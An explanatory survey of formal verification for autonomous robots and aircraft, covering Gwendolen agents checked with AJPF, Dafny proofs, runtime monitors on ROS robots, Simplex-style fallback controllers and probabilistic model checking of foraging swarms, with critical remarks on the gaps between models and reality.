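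Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, give the agent a smaller role. Standard navigation software drives a wheeled inspection robot, using probabilistic methods that nobody has verified. A Gwendolen agent watches the laser scanner and can override it. The requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The agent has a single plan: when it believes `too_close`, it sends a stop command and adds the belief `stopped`. AJPF verified the property

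□ (B too_close → ◇ B stopped)

"Eventually" replaces "immediately" because AJPF cannot express deadlines. The agent also adds `stopped` as soon as it has sent the command, even if the wheels are still turning.

The published excerpt of the environment model supplies `stopped` at random but never supplies `too_close`. If the rest of the model doesn't supply it either, the agent never believes that it is too close, and the property would hold even if the agent's only plan were missing.

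The agent's command has an effect only if it takes priority over the navigation software. A small Python program, the interceptor, normally passes speed commands to the wheels but replaces them with zero when the agent requests a stop. Benjumea and colleagues rewrote its logic in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover, and proved that this version does both. In the Dafny version, a stop request remains in force until another message cancels it, but the real interceptor, as they describe it, resumes normal driving when no new stop signals arrive.

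Benjumea and colleagues then tested the complete system in a simulated waste store, where the agent had to stop the robot so often that they adjusted the navigation software. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and it stopped every time. The agent and the navigation software still share a computer and a laser scanner, so one fault could disable both. The researchers plan to use separate hardware in a final version. They also note that stopping is not always safe, because the robot may stop beside a hazard. They say a full safety case would have to define which states are safe and how the robot should recover.

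## An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air: how much of the world to model

Researchers wrote most of the requirements for the satellites and cars, but aviation already has a rulebook. The UK's Rules of the Air, about 15,000 words long when these studies began, cover matters such as who gives way, when an aircraft may taxi and how close it may fly to people and buildings. If an agent program takes over a pilot's decisions, regulators will want evidence that it follows these rules too. Researchers at the University of Liverpool and Daresbury Laboratory tried to produce some of that evidence by model checking.

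### From written rules to formulas

Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, began with three rules:

- Two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right.
- An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft may not taxi without permission.

The researchers picked the first two rules partly because those rules can conflict. They left out rules that mention specific heights or distances, and they found many others hard to formalise because the wording is imprecise or depends on ideas such as likelihood or another pilot's intention. They also had to simplify the aerodrome rule. A controller, a ground signal or the pattern of traffic can each permit a right turn, and the researchers combined these into a single yes/no fact, "told otherwise".

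The Gwendolen agent satisfied all three formulas. The researchers then inserted a fault to test whether AJPF would detect it. When an intruder appeared just as the aircraft needed to correct its course, the faulty program dealt with both, turning right to avoid the intruder and then left to navigate. AJPF reported a violation of the head-on rule.

The researchers also considered an approaching aircraft that drops its left wing, a sign that it is about to turn left. That turn would take it to the unmanned aircraft's right, so turning right, as the rule requires, would make a collision more likely. They added plans that make the agent turn left instead. The program now broke the rule as written, so they replaced the formula with three, which cover an intruder that intends to turn right, one that intends to turn left, and one whose intention is unknown. They defend the exception as airmanship,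 the judgement expected of a competent pilot. AJPF confirmed that the new program satisfied the new formulas, but pilots and regulators would have to judge whether the exception is a good one.

### Three collision rules, one formula

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, a later study by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, uses a more complete virtual aircraft called VEC123. Its Gwendolen agent, the Executive, takes the aircraft through phases such as taxiing, take-off, cruise and landing. The Executive repeatedly polls seven subsystems, including the fuel sensors, the route planner, the radio link to air traffic control and a sensor that detects other aircraft. Polling them in turn prevents a flood of messages and reduces the number of states to search.

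The study lists 23 properties. Seven come from the Rules of the Air and fourteen from interviews with experts about airmanship. The remaining two belong to the fuel check and the distance experiment described below.

The rule about permission to taxi translates easily:

□ (B taxying → B taxi_clearance_given)

One formula requires that whenever the Executive believes it is taxiing, it also believes it has clearance. Two similar formulas cover lining up on the runway and taking off. The result still depends on the planner choosing only routes that the clearance covers, and on the flight control system not taking off when the Executive's command was to taxi.

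The rules about collisions lose more in translation. Three of them became the same formula:

□ (B intruder_aircraft → ◇ B emergency_avoid)

If the Executive believes there is an intruder, it must eventually believe that it has entered the "emergency avoid" phase of flight.

| Rule | What the formula leaves to the rest of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right | The planner must choose a route to the right |
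| The commander must take all possible measures to avoid a collision | The emergency phase must be the best response available |
| An aircraft must not fly so close to another that it creates a danger of collision | The sensor must detect every intruder, and the planner's routes must avoid other aircraft |

In all three cases, the flight control system must also fly the planned route correctly. Webster and colleagues consider the formula adequate because the Executive can respond to an intruder only by entering the emergency phase. That is a reasonable argument about the Executive, but the formula no longer includes turning right. The first study's formula included the direction because the agent chose it there. The new formula would still hold if an engineer installed a planner that always turned left, or if the Executive entered the emergency phase only after the collision.

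Other translations are looser or stricter than the original. One airmanship requirement is that the commander pays attention to air traffic control. Its formula, □◇ B polled(atc), requires the Executive to keep checking the radio link, but checking once an hour would satisfy it. Another rule forbids an aircraft without radio contact from setting off for certain aerodromes when it expects poor visibility there. The formula requires such an aircraft to stay at the ramp forever, so an agent that waited for the fog to lift and then departed would violate the formula while obeying the rule.

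### A fuel belief that never went away

Some of the properties failed at first. One was a requirement about the program's own record-keeping, that the Executive should eventually delete every belief it forms about its fuel level:

□ (B fuel(level,L,N) → ◇ ¬B fuel(level,L,N))

Here L is the amount of fuel and N is the number of the message that reported it. An Executive that kept an old reading could hold two different beliefs about its fuel and approve a route based on the wrong one.

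AJPF found a violation after 5 minutes 41 seconds and 28 states. The researchers reran the check with detailed output, which showed the aircraft back at the ramp after landing at Sumburgh airport, still believing it had 200 litres of fuel. They first suspected the landing plans, but those did delete the belief. They then found that the Executive received a fuel reading at three points in its mission and deleted the reading at only two. The deletion was missing from the preparations for taxiing at the start. They added one instruction to one plan, and AJPF then verified the property in 1 hour 58 minutes 46 seconds, searching 365 states. The second check took longer because AJPF can stop at the first violation, but has to finish the search to show that there is none.

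The researchers had missed the error in flight simulator trials because they always gave the virtual aircraft enough fuel. The mistake would have affected a flight only if fuel was short and the Executive used the wrong reading. The formula is still weaker than it needs to be, since it allows an old reading to remain for a while after a new one arrives. A property forbidding two readings at the same time would address the danger directly.

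### Implicit and explicit environment models

Like the satellite checks, these checks used an implicit environment model, which represented the outside world only through the messages that reached the agent. The model represented an intruder only as a sensor alert, with no position or speed.

One of the rules forbids an aircraft to fly within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure, but an implicit model does not represent distances. In the first version of the corresponding property, the sensor sends a message called `alert500`, and an airborne Executive that receives it must eventually enter the emergency phase. The number is only part of the message's name, so renaming the message `alert5` would make no difference to the check.

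Webster and colleagues needed an explicit model, with positions, headings and speeds, to state the rule as a distance. They also had to interpret the rule, which comes from the regulations on low flying. The rule on keeping aircraft apart gives no figure, so they assumed that 500 feet was the minimum safe distance between aircraft at all times in flight.

Extra physical detail can make a check less general. If the modelled intruder never approaches head-on, the sensor never sends its alert, and AJPF never examines the plans that respond to it. The implicit model would have included the alert regardless. Webster and colleagues therefore recommend using several models with different amounts of detail.

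### The 500-foot experiment

The explicit model reproduced one encounter that the researchers had already run in the flight simulator. The unmanned aircraft flies straight while a single intruder approaches head-on without changing course, and both stay at constant altitude. When the intruder comes within sensor range, the Executive enters the emergency phase and the aircraft turns right. Once the sensor no longer detects the intruder, the aircraft turns left to resume its route. The sensor was a placeholder that detected any aircraft within 20,000 feet, whether or not it was on a collision course.

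The researchers took the headings for the two turns, and the time between them, from a recording of the simulation. They also reduced the Executive to the core plans it needed for this manoeuvre. The property was

□ ¬B separation_unsafe

and the environment model supplied the belief `separation_unsafe` exactly when the two aircraft were less than 500 feet apart. Within the model, then, a statement about the agent's belief was also a statement about distance.

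Webster, Cameron and colleagues first used AJPF to check a single run with a sensor range of 20,000 feet. They then varied the range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the property held in all 1,001 runs. *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation* reports that the aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart with the longest range and 944 feet apart with the shortest.

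In the flight simulator, with a range of 20,000 feet, they passed only 820 feet apart. The researchers traced part of the difference to the turns. The modelled aircraft changed heading instantly, for example from 0° to 10.6°, so it began to move out of the intruder's path too soon. The simulated aircraft turned at 0.83° per second and would need about 13 seconds for the same turn. Adding this turn rate brought the model closer to the simulator:

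| Version | How the aircraft turns | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| First model | Instantly | 1,129 ft |
| Revised model | At 0.83° per second | 929 ft |
| Flight simulator | Gradually, with detailed flight dynamics | 820 ft |

AJPF verified the property again for the whole set of sensor ranges. The researchers suggest that the remaining 109-foot difference may come from the time the aircraft takes to roll into a turn, which they did not model.

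Both of AJPF's results were correct for the model it checked, but the first model overestimated the separation by 309 feet, or 38 per cent. Overestimating separation is more dangerous than underestimating it. If the rule had required 900 feet, both versions of the model would have passed at the full sensor range, but the simulated aircraft would have broken the rule. Under the actual limit of 500 feet, the simulated aircraft had 320 feet to spare at that range. The researchers give no simulator figure for shorter ranges. If the separation fell by the same 185 feet as in the first model, it would be about 635 feet at the shortest range, which is still legal but leaves a much smaller margin.

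*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) states the general principle that a guarantee about a model carries over to the real system if the assumptions connecting the two are true. The first version of the 500-foot model assumed that the aircraft turns instantly. That assumption was false, so the proof did not support any conclusion about the simulated aircraft, even though that aircraft did keep its distance. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on systems that combine software with physical machinery, and found that authors often underspecify those about sensing and perception.

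Comparing the model with the simulator was a good way to expose a false assumption, but it provides limited validation. The researchers took the turn rate from the same encounter they used to judge the improvement, so the closer agreement is weak evidence that the model would match the simulator in other encounters. The simulator is also a model, and nobody flew VEC123 as a real aircraft.

### Is checking one run just testing?

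The first check covered a single run because it modelled one intruder on a fixed course and one sensor range. Webster and colleagues argue that even in so simple a case, model checking is more than ordinary testing. A model checker, they say, examines every step of the run against a formally stated property and, if the property fails, reports the sequence of states that led to the failure.

The advantages they cite over a test that looks only at the final outcome are real, but a runtime monitor attached to an ordinary simulation could also check every step and record what led to a failure. Model checking is distinctive because it explores every alternative, and the single run had none. The check of 1,001 sensor ranges did have alternatives, but a program that ran 1,001 simulations in a loop would cover the same cases. Neither method would cover a range between the one-metre steps.

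The researchers propose varying the intruder's starting point, speed and heading as well. This would make the evidence much stronger, but combining the 1,001 sensor ranges with 100 speeds and 360 headings would give about 36 million encounters. Deduction can avoid this enumeration. André Platzer and Edmund Clarke, for example, used a proof assistant to show that a roundabout manoeuvre for two aircraft is free of collisions in every case their equations describe.

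### False alarms and missed behaviour

An environment model can be wrong by allowing too much or too little, and the consequences differ.

An over-approximation allows every real input sequence and some that cannot occur. It is safe for "never" properties because the checker tries all the real sequences, but some of the violations it reports may be false alarms, which Dennis and colleagues call "false negatives".

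It can be hard to tell which alarms are false. Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could report to their cruise-control agent that the driver is braking and accelerating at once, which few drivers do. If someone removed this combination from the check as unrealistic, the check would miss a real fault.

"Eventually" properties are especially prone to false alarms. One of VEC123's properties requires that, after a notice of closed airspace, the Executive requests a diversion, receives a route and tells the planner to put it into effect. If the model allows the planner never to reply, the property fails even if the Executive behaves correctly. The modeller has to assume that the planner always replies, and the result depends on that assumption.

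Leaving out something that the real surroundings can do is more dangerous, because the checker never tries the missing cases and reports success without any sign that they are absent. The 500-foot model omitted a second intruder, a climbing intruder and one approaching from the side. The 23-property study also assumed that sensors are always accurate, which excludes an intruder that produces no alert. Webster, Fisher and colleagues, in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, examined that case with PRISM, using a simpler model of an aircraft whose sensor detects 95 per cent of approaching objects. The probability that the aircraft always took avoiding action when it should was only 87 per cent. This is probably because the property must hold throughout a flight, which can include several encounters. Three encounters, for instance, would give 0.95³,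 or about 86 per cent.

Dennis and colleagues chose the inputs for their checks by hand, and they hope to automate the choice so that nobody overlooks an input. *Environment Modeling During Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) proposes starting with several models written by experts, which give easily understood counterexamples but cover too few situations. Software then combines and generalises them into broader models that over-approximate the originals. Even a broad model may omit something that happens in operation, so Ferrando and Dennis, in *Toward a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, propose reusing the environment model as a runtime monitor that compares the model with the real surroundings.

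## A planetary rover: monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

A radio message takes between 4 and 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions. Because people on Earth make most of the decisions for NASA's Curiosity rover, it responds slowly to its surroundings. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020), Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues gave a simulated Curiosity an agent program that makes these decisions on board. They checked different parts of the software by different methods, and used runtime monitors to test some of the assumptions behind those checks while the simulation ran.

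The simulated rover runs on ROS (the Robot Operating System), widely used software for building robots from separate programs, called nodes, that exchange messages. The rover patrols three waypoints in turn. It should skip any waypoint where radiation is high, and it should not open its arm or mast in strong wind. A Gwendolen agent chooses each action, and three pairs of nodes carry out its commands to the wheels, arm and mast.

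### Four methods for one rover

| Part of the system | Method | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | Model checking with AJPF | If the agent sends the rover to waypoint A, it eventually believes the rover is at A |
| Interface between the agent and its surroundings | Deductive verification in Dafny | The agent selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages between the nodes that move the hardware | Model checking with FDR4 | If one node sends the arm a task, it eventually receives a result |
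| Wind and radiation readings | Runtime monitoring | The readings are positive, and conditions count as "Fine" if both are below 5 |

Cardoso and colleagues divided the work this way because no single tool could handle all of it. AJPF checks only agent programs, and the nodes are written in C++ and Python. The researchers considered it infeasible to verify that code directly, so they modelled the nodes' messages in CSP, a notation for communicating processes, and checked the model with FDR4.

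The Dafny part is also a model, which restates the agent's decisions separately from the Gwendolen program. One proved property is that the method returns "Fine" whenever wind speed and radiation are both below 5. This does not restrict the result at higher readings, so a method that always returned "Fine" would satisfy it. Another proved property is that the rover is never at waypoint B while the method reports radiation there. The same faulty method would satisfy this because it would never report radiation.

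The most direct link between the results is the monitor, which checks the running system against the constraint used in the Dafny model. Other links are informal. For instance, AJPF's result about reaching waypoint A depends on the wheels reporting back, and the CSP check covers that kind of report. But no theorem combines these two results, unlike in the vehicle platoon example, and Cardoso and colleagues left linking them for future work.

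### From events to verdicts

A runtime monitor receives a sequence of events, called a trace, which may include messages, sensor readings and commands. After each event, the monitor gives one of three verdicts on the property being checked. "True" means no continuation of the trace could violate the property, "false" means no continuation could satisfy it, and "not yet known" covers everything else. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) credits this standard scheme to Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart.

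The form of the property determines which verdicts are possible while the system is running:

| Property | When the monitor can report "true" | When it can report "false" |
|---|---|---|
| □p | Never | As soon as p fails |
| ◇p | As soon as p holds | Never |
| □(p → ◇q) | Never | Never |

In the last case, no finite trace settles whether the property holds, because a missing q may still occur, and so may another p that no q follows. A property is monitorable if every finite trace has some finite continuation that would settle whether the property holds. This property is not monitorable, so its monitor would always report "not yet known".

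Many properties that AJPF verifies have this form, including the one about reaching waypoint A. If the rover received the command and then stood still for a year, a monitor for that property would report nothing.

A deadline solves the problem because a monitor can detect a missed deadline in a finite trace. In an example from *Extending Attack-Fault Trees with Runtime Verification* (2022), a robot that measures dangerous radiation at a waypoint must leave within 10 seconds. Alternatively, a monitor can give a final verdict after the system shuts down, which is useful for analysing a test but too late to protect the robot.

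### One description for the model checker and the monitor

Verification with AJPF often depends on assumptions about the agent's surroundings. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) propose using software to generate both an environment model for AJPF and a monitor for the finished system from the same written assumptions. If the monitor receives an event that the assumptions exclude, it raises an alarm, because the system has entered a situation that AJPF never checked.

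The assumptions are written as a trace expression, which describes a set of permitted traces. The expression *a : T* permits the event *a* followed by any trace that *T* permits. *T ∨ U* permits any trace that *T* or *U* permits. Other operators combine several requirements, interleave traces or ignore irrelevant events. An expression can refer to itself, so a short definition can cover traces of any length.

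Their example is the cruise-control agent, with the assumption that the driver accelerates only when it is safe. Let `+safe` mean that the agent gains the belief that accelerating is safe, and `-safe` that it loses this belief. Let `+acc` and `-acc` do the same for the belief that the driver is accelerating. Without the events that merely repeat what the agent already believes, the trace expression is:

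```
Neither  = +safe : SafeOnly
SafeOnly = (+acc : Both) ∨ (-safe : Neither)
Both     = -acc : SafeOnly
```

The monitor starts with `Neither`. After each event, it keeps the part of the expression that describes what may happen next.

| Step | Accepted trace | What remains | Rejected trace | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `+safe` | `SafeOnly` | `+safe` | `SafeOnly` |
| 2 | `+acc` | `Both` | `-safe` | `Neither` |
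| 3 | `-acc` | `SafeOnly` | `+acc` | Nothing (alarm) |
| 4 | `-safe` | `Neither` | | |

In the rejected trace, the road stops being safe and the driver then accelerates. `Neither` permits only `+safe`, so the monitor raises an alarm.

The monitor would also raise an alarm if another car cut in while the driver was accelerating, even if the driver released the pedal a moment later, because `Both` does not permit `-safe`. The model that AJPF searches permits more behaviour here because it replaces the agent's whole set of inputs at once, so both beliefs can disappear in a single step. The researchers had not proved that the generated models match their trace expressions, and they list this as future work.

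To demonstrate the alarm, they changed the agent so that it no longer overrode a driver who accelerated in unsafe conditions. If drivers could behave in any way, AJPF could not verify that the car would always eventually be safe or braking, since a driver might never stop accelerating. It did verify this under the assumption that drivers accelerate only when it is safe. The researchers could then cause a crash in a motorway simulator by breaking that assumption. The monitor logged the violation at the moment of the unsafe acceleration, but it was not connected to anything that could have stopped the car.

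Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, added a more readable language for writing assumptions because non-specialists had found trace expressions difficult. In this version, they assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and accelerates at some point before the car reaches the speed limit. These assumptions reduced the check from 7,378 states and about 12 minutes to 2,947 states and four and a half minutes.

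The second assumption looks wrong for a cruise control, whose purpose is to reach the speed limit without the driver's help. If so, the faster check did not cover ordinary driving, and the monitor would raise an alarm the first time the car reached the limit by itself. This alarm is most useful during testing, when developers can correct the assumption, generate a new model and run AJPF again.

### A mast that fails to open

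Ferrando and colleagues also applied the method to the Curiosity simulation, with a different patrol program. The agent can receive eight beliefs from its surroundings, which gives 256 combinations at each step. AJPF ran out of memory when all of these combinations were allowed.

The researchers then added nine assumptions. Three require the wheels, mast and arm to be ready before the rover completes any movement. Two rule out contradictory reports that the mast or the arm is both open and closed, and these two alone leave 144 combinations. The other four state that every command to open or close the mast or arm succeeds. Under these assumptions, AJPF searched 10,438 states and verified a property of the patrol in 51 seconds.

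Commands to real machinery sometimes fail, so the researchers made the mast ignore a command to open. The monitor would then accept only the report that the mast was open. No report came, but a missing report is not an event, so the monitor raised no alarm until the agent issued its next command, to turn the rover. If the agent had waited instead, the monitor would have raised no alarm. A time limit on the report would fix this, and an extension that adds timing to trace expressions already exists. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) extends the notation further with probabilities.

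Monitoring took little time, averaging 0.5 milliseconds per event for the cruise control and 0.68 for the rover. The time per event did not increase over traces of about 500 events, and memory use hardly changed. The researchers measured these figures on an ordinary PC, so a spacecraft's computer might need longer. The overhead stays low because a monitor follows only the run that actually happens and, for trace expressions of this kind, the amount of data it must store never grows. But these times cover only the processing of an event after it arrives, and an alarm can come much later than the fault, as the example of the mast shows.

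### ROSMonitoring

Cardoso and colleagues built their monitor with ROSMonitoring, a tool for adding monitors to ROS robots. The user lists the channels to watch in a configuration file, and the tool generates a node that intercepts their messages. A separate program, the oracle, checks the messages against the formal property and returns the verdicts, so users can choose among several logics without changing the robot's software.

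The monitor can save messages for later analysis or check them as they arrive. When it checks them live, it can block an offending message, or issue a warning and let the message through. Blocking can prevent a bad command from reaching the wheels, but it also makes the monitor part of the robot's control system, so a fault in the monitor could stop a good command.

*ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that messages on different channels can arrive out of order. In its example, a drone's battery reports its charge on one channel, and a supervising node reports "healthy", "warning" or "critical" on another. If "critical" arrives before the 29 per cent reading that caused it, the monitor may report an error even though the supervisor was right.

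The new version stamps each message with the time it was sent. It holds messages back until it has at least one from every channel, then releases the oldest. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues prove that this restores the original order, provided that messages on any single channel arrive in sequence. But one quiet channel delays the verdicts on all the others. With blocking, the delay can become a deadlock, in which the monitor holds one message while waiting for a second, and the node that should send the second is waiting for the first.

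### Grasping a piece of space debris

Researchers have also used ROSMonitoring on physical robots. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (2022), Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues studied a robotic arm intended to grip the nozzle of a discarded rocket motor and pull it closer. They wrote 20 requirements for the arm's existing software. They proved some of these in Dafny and monitored eight, both in simulation and on a laboratory testbed where a second robotic arm moved the target as if it were weightless.

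One requirement is that the gripper closes only near its chosen grasping point. The monitor for this requirement splits the verdict "not yet known" into "satisfied so far" and "violated so far". When the gripper closes, the verdict changes to "violated so far", then returns to "satisfied so far" if a message confirms that the gripper is in the right place. If the message gives a different location, or the run ends without a message, the verdict becomes "false".

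To test the monitors, Farrell and colleagues reduced the grip force to 40 newtons instead of the required 180. The target slipped out as the arm pulled it. The monitors for grip force and pulling distance both identified the fault, about 134 seconds after the first detection of the grasp. The low force reading came immediately before the message that the gripper had lost the target, so even a live monitor would have had very little time to act. These monitors read log files after the run and could not have intervened. The experiment shows that they can detect this kind of fault, but it tested only one deliberate fault and doesn't show how many others they would miss.

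The monitors also reported violations on the testbed when nothing was wrong with the grasp. The requirement for a force of exactly 180 newtons had held in simulation, but the real gripper could not always reach 180 newtons, which was its maximum. The arm's safety mode also prevented it from pulling the target at least 0.3 metres, as required. The researchers changed the force requirement to a range of 100 to 180 newtons and reduced the minimum distance to 0.2 metres.

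Relaxing a requirement until the system passes can hide a real fault, so the new limits needed their own justification. Experiments justified the force limit, and similar real cases justified the distance limit. A monitor compares behaviour with a formula, and when the two don't match, people have to decide which is wrong.

### After an alarm

A warning is useful only if something responds to it. Ferrando and colleagues suggest giving control to a person or a failsafe system, or having the agent reason about whether it is still safe. They add that a violated assumption does not necessarily mean danger. A driver who presses both pedals has created a situation outside those AJPF checked, but the car may still operate safely. Making an emergency stop after every such warning could itself cause accidents.

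Stopping is the simplest response, and it suits many ground robots. But it would be a poor choice for a rover at a waypoint with high radiation, and an aeroplane cannot stop in flight. Handing over to a person requires someone who is available and understands the situation. A rover on Mars would wait between 8 and 48 minutes for an answer to a question, even if the operators replied immediately.

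Knowing which assumption failed can help in choosing a response. The monitor in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) returns a list of the violated assumptions as the basis for automatic recovery. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) combines a check in Uppaal with a monitor for the assumptions behind that check. The combined system satisfied its safety property under a wider range of conditions than those assumptions covered.

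### A simpler controller in reserve

Another response is to switch to a controller that is less capable but easier to trust. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, the best-known design of this kind, in the 1990s. A sophisticated controller normally runs the machine while a simple, carefully verified one stands by, and a switch selects which one controls it.

The switch has to act while the machine is still in R, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep it safe, because switching later may not help. At each check, the switch leaves the sophisticated controller in charge only if nothing that controller could do before the next check would take the machine outside R.

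For a robot that approaches a wall at speed v, with a delay of ε before it starts to brake and a braking rate of b, the switch must act while the distance to the wall is still greater than

vε + v²/2b

A rover moving at 0.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds before it brakes at 2 metres per second squared, needs about 11 centimetres to stop.

Safe-ROS, the 2025 design in which a Gwendolen agent can stop a nuclear inspection robot, follows a similar principle. The unverified navigation software acts as the sophisticated controller, and stopping the robot takes the place of the simple one. Benjumea and colleagues call the agent a safety instrumented function, a term from the nuclear, chemical and oil industries for a component that takes a set action when it detects a dangerous condition. They recommend the design for structured places with well-understood hazards, where engineers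 can state the safety rules explicitly.

With the delay and braking in the example above, the agent's 5-centimetre threshold would be enough only at speeds below about 0.3 metres per second. AJPF did not check this, so a full safety argument would have to derive the threshold from the robot's top speed, its braking and the delay in its software.

The same approach can put limits on a neural network. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) calculates the least restrictive condition on a network's outputs that keeps the rest of the system safe, and uses that condition as a monitor.

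### Checking the monitor

A monitor can also be wrong. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, point out that software between the outside world and a program may change the format of the data, so that a monitor attached to the program receives something different from what the assumption describes. They therefore add a separate verification step before deployment to establish that every alarm would correspond to a real violation.

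The nuclear robot illustrates the problem. Its published code compares the laser scanner's shortest reading with 0.05 metres. The scanner measures distance from its own position, so if it is mounted more than 5 centimetres behind the front of the robot, the robot could touch an obstacle before the agent believed it was too close. The robot stopped in every laboratory test, so other settings may have corrected for this. But neither formal check covered the comparison, because the AJPF model replaced the scanner with ready-made beliefs and the Dafny proof covered only the component that passes on the stop command.

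*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* notes that most monitoring tools in use are unverified, and presents a monitor with a machine-checked proof that it reports a violation exactly when one exists under its specification. The proof was possible because every property the monitor checks can be decided from a completed record of operations. It covers only the monitor's logic, so engineers still have to show that the record is accurate.

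## Foraging robot swarms: probabilistic model checking

A foraging robot searches an area for items and carries them back to a nest. Finding an item depends partly on luck, so it is more useful to ask how likely the robot is to succeed or fail than whether it always succeeds. If the requirement is that the robot always eventually brings something back, a model checker will reject any realistic model, because there is always a possible run in which the robot never finds an item. Requirements that something never happens run into the same problem when a sensor sometimes misses things or a gripper sometimes slips.

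### Markov chains and PCTL

The simplest probabilistic model is a Markov chain. It has a set of states, an initial state, and a probability for each step from one state to another. The probabilities of all the steps out of a state add up to 1, and they depend only on the current state. Labels record which simple facts are true in each state.

A Markov decision process (MDP) also contains choices without assigned probabilities, such as which of two robots moves first or what a person will ask a robot to do. In each state, one of the available actions occurs, and that action determines the probabilities of the next states. The probability of an outcome can depend on how the choices are made, so a checker calculates the lowest and highest probabilities across all possible ways of making them.

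Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994, adds probabilities to temporal logic. One of its formulas might be

P≥0.9 [F≤100 delivered]

F is the usual symbol for "eventually". The formula requires a probability of at least 90 per cent that the robot delivers an item within 100 steps. PRISM, the probabilistic model checker, also accepts P=? in place of the limit and then computes the probability. For an MDP, the queries are Pmin=? and Pmax=?.

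### A robot with four states

A small example shows the calculation. The probabilities are invented.

| Current state | Next state |
|---|---|
| Searching | Carrying (0.2), resting (0.1) or still searching (0.7) |
| Carrying | Delivered (0.9), or searching again after dropping the item (0.1) |
| Resting | Searching (0.5) or still resting (0.5) |
| Delivered | Delivered (1) |

Suppose the question is how likely the robot is to deliver an item before it has to rest:

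P=? [¬resting U delivered]

Let s be this probability when the robot is searching, and c the probability when it is carrying. A robot that starts to rest has failed, so that step contributes nothing:

s = 0.7s + 0.2c
c = 0.9 + 0.1s

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 0.28s = 0.18, so s is 9/14, or about 64 per cent. A probabilistic model checker solves equations like these for every state of a much larger model.

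If resting doesn't count as failure, the probability of eventually delivering an item is 1. An ordinary model checker would still reject ◇delivered because the robot could search forever, even though this has probability 0. The probability of delivering an item within three steps is 30.6 per cent, which is the sum of the probabilities of doing so after finding one on the first step (0.2 × 0.9) or on the second (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9).

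### Counting robots instead of tracking them

Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, used PRISM to analyse a whole swarm of foraging robots. They took the robots' state machine from an earlier study by Wenguo Liu, Alan Winfield and Jin Sa, but left out the manoeuvres robots use to avoid each other.

| State | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Searching | Finds food with a set probability at each step, and gives up after 50 steps |
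| Grabbing | Picks up the food with probability 0.8 at each step, or loses sight of it with probability 0.1 and searches again |
| Depositing | Takes the food to the nest, which lasts 50 steps |
| Homing | Returns without food, which also lasts 50 steps |
| Resting | Waits for 50 steps, then searches again |

Tracking every robot separately would produce too many states for PRISM to check. Even without the timers, 100 robots with five states each have about 10⁷⁰ combinations, while Konur and colleagues put PRISM's limit at around 10¹⁰ states. They therefore used a counting abstraction, which records only how many robots are in each state. This reduces the 100-robot example to about 4.6 million combinations.

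A further simplification replaces each robot's random moves between states with averages. If 20 robots are searching and each has a 10 per cent chance of finding food, exactly two move to the grabbing state. Fractions round to the nearest whole robot.

The properties mostly concerned the swarm's energy. A robot uses 50 units per step when searching or grabbing, 4 when homing and 2 when resting, and each delivery adds 250. The swarm starts with 2 million units.

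| Property | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From 2,000 to 10,000 seconds, energy never falls below its starting level | Constant chance of finding food, between 0 and 1; 100 to 500 robots | Probability 0.59 |
| Energy never falls below 1.9 million units | Food becomes scarcer over time; 100 to 500 robots | Holds |
| After 2,000 seconds, at least 10 robots are always searching | Time spent resting depends on the swarm's recent success; 100 to 200 robots | Probability 0.99 |

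The figure of 0.59 seems to measure the proportion of settings in which the swarm's energy stays above its starting level, rather than the chance that a particular swarm will succeed. Once the number of robots and the chance of finding food are fixed, the averaged equations appear to be deterministic, so the energy either stays above that level or does not. An operator who knew how much food was available would need the result for that setting.

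Konur and colleagues give probabilities for grabbing and losing food but report no measurements to support them. Some evidence supports the model as a whole, since Dixon reports in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms* that it gives results similar to the original study's with the same settings.

Averages work best for large groups. If only four robots are searching, each with a 10 per cent chance of finding food, the average of 0.4 rounds to zero and the model predicts that none will find any, although there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one will. Counting robots also discards their identities and positions, so the model can show that ten are searching, but not whether one has been lost for an hour or two are about to collide.

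### Keeping a swarm together

Position is essential to the alpha algorithm, which is meant to stop a swarm of robots with short-range radios from drifting apart. Each robot moves forward and counts the neighbours within radio range. If the count falls below a threshold, α, the robot turns round. When it has enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction so that the swarm doesn't bunch together.

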